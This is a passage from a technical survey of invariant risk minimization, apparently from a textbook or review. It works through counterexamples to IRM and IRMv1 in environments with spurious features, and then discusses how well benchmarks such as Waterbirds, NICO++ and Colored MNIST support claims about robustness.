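Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that nothing in IRM's objective determines $r$, and that for images $d$ would be the number of pixels. They found a simpler count for a Gaussian model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the features are

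$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad z_{\text{sp}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The invariant features have the same average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every environment, while the average $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the other features depend on the environment. The learner's input is some mixture of all these features. Example 3 is a special case of this setup.

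Suppose the mixture is linear and the data unlimited. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, apart from degenerate cases, the best solution of IRM's constrained problem is the invariant rule if and only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. When there are too few environments and their averages $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some rule that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training error than the invariant rule. Even an exact solution of IRM's problem would then be the wrong rule.

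Two spurious dimensions and two environments are enough to see this. Let the label be a coin flip, and give every feature a variance of 1. The single invariant feature averages $\pm 1$. The spurious features $z_1$ and $z_2$ average $\pm(2, 1)$ in the first environment and $\pm(1, 2)$ in the second. Neither is stable on its own, since the best weight on $z_1$ alone is 4 in one environment and 2 in the other. But their sum averages $\pm 3$ in both environments, with a variance of 2. The best classifier on the invariant feature and this sum is the same in both: it answers $+1$ whenever

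$$2\,z_{\text{inv}} + 3\,(z_1 + z_2) > 0$$

| Rule uses | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy if the spurious averages reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| $z_1 + z_2$ | 98.3 | 1.7 |
| Both | 99.0 | 6.8 |

IRM picks the last rule. ERM picks it too, because it is also the best possible rule on the pooled data. The IRMv1 penalty is zero for this rule, so changing $\lambda$ would make no difference.

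A third environment with averages $\pm(2, 2)$ would show that the sum is not invariant, because its best weight there would be 4 instead of 3. One with averages $\pm(3, 0)$ would not, because the sum would again average $\pm 3$. An environment at $\pm(2.9, 0.2)$ would show it in principle, but the best weight would change only from 3 to 3.1, which takes a lot of data to notice. Randomly drawn averages almost never produce an exact coincidence, but someone who sets them by hand can easily create one.

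Two environments are enough for the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. Kamath and colleagues proved a general result for problems with finitely many inputs and labels. It applies when their probabilities depend on a setting, such as the colour's error rate, through a well-behaved (analytic) formula. For almost any two environments, an invariance that holds in both then holds for every value of the setting. Two are enough because a learner can group four inputs in only finitely many ways, and a second environment almost always rules out the groupings that are not invariant. By contrast, a learner can weight Gaussian features in infinitely many ways, and each environment removes only one degree of freedom.

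Whether the training environments reveal the invariant rule depends on the formula for how they vary with the setting. Kamath and colleagues also constructed a family of environments that varies continuously but not analytically. An invariance holds throughout the first quarter of the setting's range and breaks later, so even infinitely many training environments from that quarter would mislead the learner.

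### Rules that are invariant only near the training data

The guarantee for linear problems does not cover neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that having many training environments does not guarantee generalisation in the nonlinear case. They constructed a predictor that passes the invariance test in the training environments but fails elsewhere.

The construction places a ball around the typical spurious values of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls, but outside them it also outputs the spurious features, which the classifier uses as ERM would. With 100 spurious dimensions of variance 1 and balls of radius 14, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny.

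In a new environment whose averages lie far from those of every training environment, almost every example falls outside the balls and gets the same prediction ERM would give. With two training environments and 100 dimensions, a distance of 44, or about 4.4 standard deviations per dimension, is enough to put more than 99.99% of examples outside the balls. If the link between the spurious features and the label is also strongly reversed, the error rate is about 97.5% or higher.

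This result proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRMv1's objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise where each one lies. It cannot do this in Colored MNIST or Waterbirds, because every test colour or type of background also occurs in training. The result is more worrying for diversity shift, because a network trained on grass and sand may treat the background correctly on both and still rely on it in snow.

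### What the IRMv1 penalty does not detect

IRM requires that no other classifier on top of the representation would do better in any environment. IRMv1 only checks whether multiplying all predictions by a constant would help. In Kamath and colleagues' two-bit problem with 10% label noise, a spurious rule passes this weaker check.

The colour there disagrees with the label 20% of the time in the first training environment and 25% in the second. Let $u$ be the prediction when shape and colour both indicate $+1$, and $v$ the prediction when the shape indicates $+1$ and the colour $-1$. For the opposite inputs, the predictions are $-u$ and $-v$. If the colour disagrees with the label with probability $\beta$, the penalty for squared error is zero when

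$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,u^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,v^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,u + (\beta - 0.1)\,v$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a pair $(u, v)$ that satisfies the equation in two environments satisfies it in all of them. Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for the other leaves

$$(v - u)\,\big(0.8\,(u + v) - 1\big) = 0$$

If $u = v$, the colour has no effect, and the solutions are the useless rule $u = v = 0$ and the invariant rule $u = v = 0.8$. The second factor can also be zero, in which case $u + v = 1.25$ and there are two more solutions, $(0.96, 0.29)$ and $(0.29, 0.96)$. IRMv1 with a strict constraint selects the one of these four with the lowest training error, which is $(0.96, 0.29)$. The table compares half the squared error, and in its test environment the colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

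| | $u$ | $v$ | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| IRMv1, strict | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |

Strict IRMv1 does worse than ERM at test because it depends more on the colour. Its prediction falls from 0.96 to 0.29 when the colour contradicts the shape, while ERM's falls from 0.94 to 0.45. Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM's test error, but the predictor they list gives 0.30, which doesn't change the ranking.

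The penalty misses this because two errors cancel. In the first environment, the average label is 0.95 where the rule predicts 0.96, and 0.38 where it predicts 0.29. The rule's predictions are slightly too high in the common case and too low in the rare one, so no single multiplier would improve both. In the second environment, the average label is 0.50 where the rule predicts 0.29. The same prediction therefore corresponds to different average labels in the two environments, which violates IRM's condition.

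A heavier penalty would not help, because the solution moves smoothly away from ERM's towards the worse rule as $\lambda$ grows. Adding any number of environments in which the colour disagrees less than 28% of the time would still lead to the same choice.

Repeating the calculation with a share $\alpha$ of wrong labels shows that the two extra solutions exist only if $8\alpha(1-\alpha) \le 1$, which means $\alpha$ can be at most about 14.6%. In Colored MNIST, 25% of the labels are wrong, so the noise that makes the task hard for ERM also prevents this failure of IRMv1.

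All three rules in the table give the same yes-or-no answers and are 90% accurate at test, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show how they differ. The difference was also smaller in practice. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these error rates, using 100 random combinations of settings, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test error. The gap became clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately, as the two-bit calculation assumes.

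Limited data are also a problem, because a rule that is exactly invariant in the underlying distributions is only approximately invariant in a sample. Kamath and colleagues imitated this with three environments in which the shape disagreed with the label 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the time instead of 25%, with similar small deviations for the colour. Strict IRMv1 then returned the useless rule. In practice, $\lambda$ has to be large enough to outweigh the benefit of using the colour and small enough to tolerate sampling error.

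Even a learner that finds every invariant rule can choose the wrong one. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, two features each predict the label in the same way in every environment, but the second is zero, and therefore uninformative, more often in some environments than in others. If it is rarely zero in training, the rule based on it has the lower training error and IRM selects that rule. In an environment where the second feature is almost always zero, that rule is nearly useless, while the rule based on the first feature works as well as it did in training. An animal's horns might be such a feature if most of the training pictures show the head and the test pictures do not.

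### When the animal settles the label

Ahuja and colleagues call an invariant feature *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds no information about the label, as in the cows and camels example. Otherwise they call it *partially informative*, as in the three-variable chain and Colored MNIST.

IRM's constraint rules out little in the fully informative case. It excludes a representation that keeps only the background, but allows one that keeps both the animal and the background, because given both, the label depends only on the animal in every environment. A rule that makes no mistakes also satisfies the constraint, so IRM and ERM have the same lowest-error solutions.

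Such a rule can still depend on the background. Let the animal feature $a$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, let the background feature $b$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, and let the model's output be

$$10\,(2a + b)$$

The classifier's output has the correct sign for all four combinations of animal and ground. With logistic loss, the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is the average of $-m/(1 + e^{m})$, where $m$ is the size of a correct output. The smallest $m$ is 10, for animals on the unusual ground. If 3% of the animals are on unusual ground, the squared gradient is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, so the penalty would add almost nothing to the loss even with a weight of a million. But if a test picture has a background feature of $-4$, perhaps because the whole frame is bright sand, the output for a cow is $-20$ and the classifier answers "camel".

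A large network can also fit the training data perfectly by classifying by the background and memorising the few training pictures where that gives the wrong answer. Its training error is then close to zero in every environment, and so is the penalty, but the network misclassifies every new cow on sand. Label noise does not prevent this, since networks can also memorise wrong labels, but they then have to memorise far more pictures.

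### Why ERM keeps a background it does not need

If the animal alone is enough for a perfect fit, it is not obvious why ERM would use the background. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) studied linear classifiers in this situation and identified two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

Geometric skew concerns the solution that training approaches in the long run. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the *maximum-margin* solution, which is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Using the background to classify the many pictures with the usual background and memorising the few exceptions can require smaller weights than recognising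 the animal in every picture.

Suppose that the animal feature has strength 0.5 and the background feature strength 1, and that each picture has a detail of strength 10 that no other picture shares. There are 5,000 pictures of animals on their usual ground and 50 exceptions. A classifier that uses only the animal needs a weight of 2, so its sum of squares is 4, while the maximum-margin solution has a sum of squares of 1.7. In the maximum-margin classifier's output for a new picture, the animal contributes 0.42 and the background 0.56. These add up to 0.98 in favour of the right answer when the animal is on its usual ground, but on the unusual ground they give $0.42 - 0.56 = -0.14$, so the classifier gets the new picture wrong even though it classifies every training picture correctly.

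With 500 exceptions instead of 50, the animal contributes 0.82 and the background 0.14, so a new cow on sand is classified correctly. This happens because memorising 500 pictures would require a larger weight norm than relying on the animal. If the pictures had no details unique to each one, the maximum-margin solution would give the background no weight, even with a single exception.

Statistical skew concerns the time that gradient descent takes to approach its long-run solution. Leave out the private details, give both features strength 1, and let a share $p$ of the animals stand on their usual ground. The weight on the background then settles near

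$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

while the weight on the animal keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For $p = 0.97$, the background weight settles at 1.74. With a step size of 1, it is still about half the animal weight after 100 steps, and falls to a tenth of it only after about 100 million. The classifier gets all four combinations of animal and ground right long before that, but it remains vulnerable to test pictures with an unusually strong background. If usual and unusual grounds were equally common, the formula would give zero, which is one reason why balancing the groups helps.

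Neither skew depends on whether the background's link to the label varies between environments. A method can therefore reduce both without comparing environments, for example by weighting the groups equally.

### How much the environments differ

The conditions so far concern whether unlimited data would single out the invariant rule. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ask how much data and computation are needed to find that rule. Most of their statistical results assume that all variables are jointly Gaussian and that the label is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise. The input has $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant.

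In their main model, each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and the multiple depends on the environment. If it is the same everywhere, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. If the environments differ in every spurious direction, which requires at least $d - k + 1$ of them, the features are identifiable apart from degenerate cases. That is the count Rosenfeld and colleagues found, although here it is only a sufficient condition. The number of examples needed per environment is then proportional to

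$$\frac{k\,(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how much the spurious features change between them. Halving the differences between environments quadruples the number of examples needed, whereas halving the number of environments only doubles it.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on synthetic data that by default had 20 features, four of them invariant, and four environments. At $\gamma = 0.1$, their method found 20% of the invariant features, no better than choosing four features at random. At $\gamma = 0.6$, it found all of them. Four environments were enough for 16 spurious features because each feature had its own column, so the method could check one column at a time. The count of $d - k + 1$ matters when every column mixes invariant and spurious features, as in the scrambled unit tests.

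They also report a result on coloured digits that their theory does not explain. With $\gamma = 0$, the colour is equally reliable in all training environments, so comparing them gives no reason to discard it. IRM nevertheless had a worst-group accuracy of 61%, compared with 54% for ERM. The advantage must come from something other than invariance, and the penalty may have acted as regularisation. A higher score for an invariance method is therefore weak evidence that it has used differences between the environments, unless the experimenters also run it on environments that do not differ.

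For their main theorem, Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant feature from a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm for finding it (one whose running time grows only polynomially) would contradict an unproven hardness assumption. A well-known conjecture about finding hidden groups in random networks motivates this assumption but does not imply it.

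The theorem also applies to spurious features more narrowly than the paper's title suggests. The hard part of the construction is finding a hidden combination of inputs that predicts the label, and the theorem assumes from the start that this is hard. The feature that changes between environments has its own column, and two environments are enough to detect it. The theorem shows that identifiability doesn't guarantee a practical algorithm, but it doesn't show that removing a known kind of shortcut, such as a background, is computationally hard.

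### What a search for invariance returns

Arjovsky and colleagues tied the invariant predictor to the direct causes of the label. Patel's preprint *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) qualifies this connection. Patel calls a set of variables invariant if the whole distribution of the label, given those variables, is the same in every environment. He assumes that no environment changes the equation for the label or its noise. This is stricter than what Arjovsky and colleagues assume in their chain, where the noise varies across environments.

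Under two further conditions, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all direct causes of the label and none of its effects. There are usually several such sets, and the smallest contains only the direct causes. For example, if $X_0$ causes $X_1$ and $X_1$ causes $Y$, then $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_0, X_1\}$ are both invariant.

One condition is that the label's distribution given any set of variables that contains an effect of the label must differ between environments. This fails, for example, when two environments in a chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ differ only in the distribution of $X_1$. The distribution of the label $Y$ given $X_1$ and $X_2$ is then the same in both, so a test for invariance does not rule out the spurious variable $X_2$. The other condition is that the label's distribution must also differ given any set that omits a cause. This can fail when one cause has such a strong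 effect that changes in the others no longer affect the label.

The smallest invariant set may be the wrong target for prediction. In Example 3, no feature causes the label and the coin flip is the same everywhere, so the smallest invariant set is empty and leaves no features to predict from.

Patel tested the theory only on synthetic data. With few variables and 500 to 2,000 examples, his procedure accepted 92% to 100% of the larger invariant sets, as predicted. Large differences between environments make invariance more informative, but they can also make it harder to test, because the environments' examples then occupy different regions and this can look like a change in the label's behaviour. On linear data, two natural tests wrongly rejected the true causes 49% and 100% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. The test he adopted did so 6% to 9% of the time, depending on the kind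 of data.

### How a shortcut disappears as the penalty grows

Another preprint, Wang, He and Cui (2026), *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, compares the paths that different methods take as their penalties become heavier. The theory borrows from the physics of phase transitions and applies near the point where the shortcut has almost no influence. It is exact only for a simple model in which a feature's influence on the prediction is the product of two weights. That influence is then

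$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\ |a| - \sqrt{\mu\,(\mu + \lambda_2 \gamma)}\,\big)}{m + \lambda_4 \gamma}$$

Here $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $\gamma$ measures how much its behaviour varies between environments, $\mu$ is the strength of ordinary weight decay, and $m$ is the curvature of the loss. The penalty weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ represent two types of method. Increasing $\lambda_2$ lowers the numerator until the feature has no influence. Increasing $\lambda_4$ raises the denominator, so the influence shrinks but never reaches zero.

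With $a = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.1$, $m = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the shortcut's influence without a penalty is 0.4. It falls to zero at $\lambda_2 = 2.4$, whereas $\lambda_4 = 9$ still leaves 0.04. An equally predictive feature with variability $\gamma = 0.1$ would keep some influence until $\lambda_2 = 24$. For $\lambda_2$ between 2.4 and 24, the first type of penalty therefore removes the shortcut and keeps the more stable feature, but reduces that feature's influence.

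Wang and colleagues place methods that match average features between environments in the first type, and V-REx and Fishr in the second. IRMv1 starts like the second type, but further terms can make the shortcut's influence rise and fall as the penalty grows, with a sudden drop at large values. Group DRO reduces the shortcut's influence early and may then leave a constant amount of it. Wang and colleagues found similar patterns in small neural networks, although the changes happened at different penalty weights.

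These patterns could help interpret a failed run. If a V-REx model still uses the colour a little, a heavier penalty should reduce that reliance further. With IRMv1, a heavier penalty may make things worse, and a search over a few widely spaced values of $\lambda$ can miss the useful range. But the formula requires a known $\gamma$, and Wang and colleagues concede that a finite number of training environments does not determine it without further assumptions.

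### Finding the cause of a failure

A high test error can have at least three causes: the optimiser may not have minimised the training objective, the objective may be the wrong one, or the training data may not contain enough information to identify the invariant rule. In a synthetic task, the designer can often tell which cause applies, because they know the invariant rule and can calculate its value under the objective.

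If the invariant rule has a better value of the method's objective than the trained model, the optimiser failed to find a better solution. This happened to IRMv1 in Example 2, where a rule with large weights on the animal has almost no error and almost no penalty. The result is therefore not evidence against invariance as a criterion.

If the trained model has the better value, improving the optimiser will not help. On Colored MNIST, the penalty weight may just be too small. In the two-bit problem with 10% label noise, the cause is the penalty itself, since the full IRM condition selects the shape from the same two environments. In the Gaussian example with $z_1 + z_2$, the full condition fails too. The training data would look the same if that sum were the stable feature and $z_{\text{inv}}$ were the one about to change, so only outside knowledge could determine which to use.

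A task can also be solvable by one criterion but not by another. In Spawrious's one-to-one tasks, the environments help methods that match feature distributions but not IRM. IRM fails there because it does not suit the task, which is not a reason to expect it to fail on a task whose environments change the link between place and breed.

Nobody can write down the invariant rule for photographs, but a network trained on every combination of animal and background can stand in for it. Computing the method's objective for that network on the original biased training data would give approximately the same comparison.

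## From a benchmark score to a claim about robustness

When a method fails on a designed task, the designer can often find out why. A success is harder to interpret, because few people care about the cows and camels themselves. They want to know whether a method M that scores well on the task will also resist spurious features elsewhere, for example in hospital scans. That conclusion needs at least four premises besides the score:

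1. The score reflects how much the trained model uses the spurious feature.
2. The method earned the score, and not the way someone tuned it.
3. The assumptions that M relies on also hold in the target data.
4. The shift in the target data is of the same kind as the shift in the benchmark.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what benchmark results justify, compares the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, which can break if one span fails. An argument can also be doubtful even though each of its premises is plausible. If each of the four premises has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is only 0.41. If one of them is false, M may still work in the hospital, but the benchmark score is then not a good reason to expect it.

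### Evidence for the four premises

One can test whether a score reflects use of the background by changing how strongly the background is linked to the label and checking whether the score changes. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) lists results for the standard Waterbirds data, where 95% of the birds are on their usual background, and for a version where all of them are. ERM's worst-group accuracy is 64.9% on the first and 46.4% on the second, as one would expect if the network uses the background. LfF, which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong, falls from 79.1% to 61.5%. Its lead over ERM is about 14 points on the first and 15 on the second, so the lead does not depend on the birds on unusual backgrounds. But LfF loses almost as many points as ERM when those birds are removed, which suggests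 that its network still uses the background.

Readers often cannot tell from published tables whether a score came from the method or the tuning. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 82.2% in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, 89.9% in *SAGE* (2026), and 91.6% in the comparison by Yadav and colleagues. Since the method and benchmark are the same, the range of more than nine points must come from the settings, the network, the selection rule or chance. Many new methods claim a smaller lead than that. The best evidence is a comparison like DomainBed's, in which one team tunes and trains every method the same way. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) instead copies competing methods' scores from the original papers where available, which does not control for tuning.

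Some of a method's assumptions can be checked. Group DRO needs training examples from every group, and anyone who has labelled the backgrounds can count them. IRM needs the correlation between background and label to differ between environments, which can also be measured. But no one can check in advance whether the supposedly invariant feature will keep the same relation to the label in a hospital that has not yet supplied data.

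One can identify the kind of shift by estimating correlation shift and diversity shift, if some target data exist, or by reasoning from how the data will arise. A score on Waterbirds is relevant when the relation between a familiar cue and the label changes, but much less so when new scanners produce images unlike any in training. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular OOD benchmarks contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation.

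### Kinds of validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the social sciences' vocabulary for measurement to computer systems. A *construct* is a property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from measurements. The paper's example is socioeconomic status, which one might infer from income. For the cows and camels, the construct is a method's ability to keep a classifier from relying on spurious features, and the measurement is accuracy on pictures such as cows on sand.

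*Construct validity* is the extent to which the measurements capture the construct and are meaningful and useful. Suppose the beach pictures show cows from much further away than the pasture pictures do. Low accuracy on the beach pictures might then reflect how small the cows appear, and a method could raise accuracy by recognising small animals better. Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is a matter of degree.

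*Convergent validity* is the extent to which measurements correlate with other, already validated measurements of the same construct. One could rank methods by their accuracy on cows on sand and by another accepted test of background use, then compare the rankings. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with poorly validated measures gives a false sense of security. If both tests use cut-out animals, for example, the rankings may agree because methods that cope with rough edges score well on both.

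The opposite check, for *discriminant validity*, is whether the scores also track things they should not. If methods ranked the same on cows on sand as on cows on grass, the test would probably be measuring general skill at recognising cows. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made both checks on 56 benchmarks with 53 language models. One benchmark meant to measure social bias produced a ranking closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. Two tests can therefore agree because they were built in similar ways.

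*External validity* is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. Even a perfect measurement of how much a network relies on grass might not apply to X-rays. The first two premises concern construct validity, and the other two external validity.

Models may keep the same ranking on new data even if their scores change. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study in which researchers collected a new test set in the same way as ImageNet's. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their order stayed the same. If this also held for benchmarks of spurious features, a researcher could at least trust Waterbirds to identify the better method.

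### What a failed test can refute

If someone claims that M finds the invariant feature whenever the environments differ enough, one task with such environments on which M fails refutes the claim. The two-bit problem with 10% label noise refuted it for IRMv1. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, likewise found that small changes to the best predictor can make IRMv1 unstable, so that it generalises worse than ERM. Simple tasks are good for this purpose because a failure on them has few other explanations.

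A method can pass a benchmark for reasons that do not apply elsewhere, so passing does not establish that the method is robust. Turning every image grey gives 73% accuracy on Colored MNIST, more than IRM achieves, but it would do little to stop a classifier from mistaking a cow for a camel because the cow is standing on sand.

The most serious objection to this asymmetry rests on the physicist Pierre Duhem's argument that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. A failed test counts against the method, the optimiser, the settings and the suitability of the task taken together, so the method's inventors can blame the optimiser, the settings or the task instead. For example, Wang and colleagues write that Examples 3 and 3s of the unit tests "cannot properly examine" their algorithm ISR-Cov, because the data break one of its assumptions. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution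 Generalization problem?*, which introduced IGA, leaves out Examples 1 and 1s because the relation between the invariant features and the target is not fully constant there. When Aubin and colleagues ran IGA on those two problems, it did worse than ERM.

Such exclusions are legitimate if the inventors narrow their claim to match. For example, ISR-Cov's success on the altered Example 3 supports a claim only about data in which the spurious noise differs between environments, so anyone who wants to use ISR-Cov has to check that their data meets this condition. The failed test is still useful because it showed that the claim needs this condition.

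The objection is stronger against modest claims, such as that M usually helps. One failure does not refute such a claim, and a success gives it some support. The strength of the evidence in either case depends on the test. If useful methods pass 90% of the time and useless ones 50%, a pass multiplies the odds that a method is useful by 1.8, and a failure divides them by 5. But if useful methods pass only 50% of the time, because they often fail for incidental reasons, and useless ones pass 10%, a pass multiplies the odds by 5 and a failure divides them by only 1.8. In Example 2, badly scaled inputs make IRMv1 fail while plain least squares succeeds, and neither result shows much about invariance. The asymmetry thus holds for universal claims, but for the claims that matter to most users it depends on how often good methods fail the test and bad ones pass it.

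### When benchmarks rank methods differently

In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets with rare groups, and found that the algorithms helped with some kinds of shift but not others. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun start from the software and results of that study, known as SubpopBench, in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, though they count 22 methods rather than 20.

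Bell and colleagues computed the correlation between methods' published worst-group accuracies for each pair of benchmarks. Waterbirds correlated only mildly with CelebA, a set of face photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender the spurious feature, and negatively with NICO++. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer of a network on a small set with groups of equal size, was the best method on Waterbirds but second-worst on NICO++. The scores were not bunched near a ceiling, with standard deviations across methods of 6.2 points around an average of 78.4% on Waterbirds and 5.8 points around an average of 37.8% on NICO++.

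For *NICO++* (2022), Zhang, He and colleagues collected 232,400 real photographs of 80 categories by searching the web for phrases such as "dog sitting on grass". Each category appears in ten shared contexts, such as water or dim light, and ten of its own. They wanted to test recognition in unseen contexts, and argued that such a benchmark should have large changes in the images and only small changes in how images relate to labels. Yu and colleagues explain that datasets for this purpose usually have fairly balanced contexts and are scored by average accuracy, whereas datasets like Waterbirds are deliberately unbalanced and scored by accuracy on the worst group. SubpopBench scores both kinds by worst-group accuracy. A method that rebalances groups has much less to correct in NICO++, so a different ranking of methods is not surprising.

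Chance may also have played a part. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, they reported three scores for NICO++, 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, which equal 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45. Each score is an average over three runs. These scores would result if the hardest group had 15 test images and the methods differed by one image in one run. With so few images, the sampling error of a score is about 12 points, twice the standard deviation between methods. A method ranked at random among 22 would finish in the bottom two about one time in eleven. First place on Waterbirds is not stable either. In the new runs, it went to LISA, a method that trains on blends of pairs of images, with 87.0%.

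### Three requirements and a measure of difficulty

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark of spurious correlations:

- *ERM failure.* A network trained by ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- *Discriminative power.* Different methods should get different scores. They measure the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
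- *Convergent validity.* The benchmark should rank methods as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

The last requirement needs a definition of "similar". How often the spurious feature and the label go together is not enough. If random noise replaced every background in Waterbirds, the recorded background would still predict the bird, but no network could see it. The difficulty also depends on how easily a model learns the spurious feature and the true one. Bell and colleagues therefore train the same network twice, once by ERM and once with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size, and define

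$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here $X^{\text{WG}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}$ are the images and labels of the worst test group, $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the reweighted network and $M_{\text{ERM}}$ the ordinary one. $K$ measures how much more probability the reweighted network gives to the correct labels in that group. If the ordinary network gives "cow" a probability of 0.2 for a cow on sand and the reweighted one gives it 0.75, then $K = \log(0.75/0.2) = 1.32$. $K$ is zero if both networks give the correct labels the same probability. As written, the formula would give larger values for larger groups, but the reported values run only from −0.47 to 2.39, so they are probably averages per example.

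Bell and colleagues checked $K$ on altered datasets. $K$ rose when they strengthened the spurious link in Waterbirds and CelebA, and fell when they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds. Replacing those backgrounds with plain grey lowered it as much as full noise did. When they removed the link first, background noise no longer lowered $K$. Adding noise to the birds raised $K$, because noisy birds are harder to classify without using the background. Randomly changing some of the background labels made $K$ less able to detect the spurious link.

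They also built two new benchmarks as controls. Citybirds uses the procedure and group sizes of Waterbirds but places the birds on either streets and city centres or farms and fields. It should behave like Waterbirds, and its $K$ is the same. In Animals vs. Plants (AvP), a network must tell animals from plants in photographs from Asia and Europe, again with the group sizes of Waterbirds. The continent is spuriously correlated with the label in training, but a simple classifier on pretrained features could not recognise the continent better than chance. A network can therefore hardly use the correlation, and $K$ is only 0.22.

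To test convergent validity, Bell and colleagues plotted each benchmark's correlation with the others against the difference in $K$ and fitted a line. The last column of the table shows how much the correlation falls when the difference in $K$ grows by 1, so higher is better. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups (ERM) | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
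|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
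| AvP | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-9 meets none of the three requirements, and that AvP and MultiNLI fail only on convergent validity. They treat the other seven benchmarks in the table as valid, along with NICO++, whose $K$ is −0.47.

### How much these verdicts can bear

The requirements have no numerical thresholds. AvP and MetaShift have the same spread across methods, and ERM's accuracy varies between groups in both. AvP, which Bell and colleagues designed to have no usable spurious feature, therefore meets the first two requirements and fails only convergent validity. That test relies on a line through at most ten points per benchmark.

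The verdict on MultiNLI is weaker still. Bell and colleagues note that one cannot compare $K$ between different types of network, and they used one type for images and another for text. But only two of the benchmarks consist of text, so the line for MultiNLI must include comparisons with image benchmarks. The verdict on ImageNet-9 applies only to its use in SubpopBench, which takes the unaltered photographs without background labels. It does not affect the swapped-background comparison that Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues made with the same collection.

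Citybirds supports the claim that $K$ is stable when only the type of scene changes. It is less useful as evidence of convergent validity because it uses the same birds, cut-out edges and group sizes as Waterbirds. Two benchmarks this similar would probably rank methods alike even if they measured only tolerance of pasted edges. Even if all the benchmarks ranked methods alike, the ranking could still mislead a hospital. For instance, Bell and colleagues chose every model in these experiments by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels that a hospital may not have.

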